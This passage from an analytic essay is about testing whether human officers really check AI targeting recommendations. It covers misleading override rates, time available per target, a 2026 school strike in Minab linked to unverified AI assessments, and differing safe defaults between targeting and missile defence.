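Testers should be careful about relying on how often people overrule the machine, because that rate can be meaningless. Suppose a targeting aid makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and a tired officer rejects 100 of them at random. The officer's 10% rejection rate matches the machine's error rate, but on average the officer has stopped only ten wrong recommendations and rejected 90 good ones. To find out how many mistakes the officer catches, testers have to include cases whose right answer they know. They should use replays of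 old cases, since a deliberately wrong target in a live queue could get someone killed.

Another simple check is to calculate how much time officers have for each target. If ten officers each work eight hours and have to approve 1,000 targets between them, they have 4.8 minutes per target, even if they take no breaks. If checking the original intelligence takes 20 minutes, they cannot be doing it for most targets, whatever the procedure requires.

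The American military used AI to analyse intelligence and suggest targets in the 2026 war against Iran, which made targeting much faster. On 28 February a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi presents the strike as a case of relying on AI assessments without properly verifying the intelligence behind them. The use of AI in the campaign does not prove that AI caused this strike, since people also bomb the wrong building when they work from old information. To determine the cause, investigators would need a record of what the system recommended, what the officers could see and how long they looked at it. Armed forces could keep such records for every approval.

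Mistakes in targeting are often harder to discover than mistakes in air defence. A crew that shoots down a friendly aircraft usually learns of the mistake within hours, but an officer who approves a wrong target may never hear about it unless somebody investigates on the ground. Without those investigations, the recorded error rate will be too low, and officers will not learn which of the machine's recommendations to doubt.

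The safe default when no one has answered also differs between choosing targets and missile defence. An officer choosing targets can nearly always leave one off the list until someone has checked it, but a crew under missile attack may die if its system waits for an answer. Directive 3000.09 reflects this by exempting some supervised defensive weapons from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. The exemption makes sense when nearly everything in the sky is an incoming missile. Firing without waiting was dangerous in 2003, when Patriot crews faced mostly friendly traffic. Commanders would need to repeat the test whenever the mix of missiles and friendly aircraft changes.
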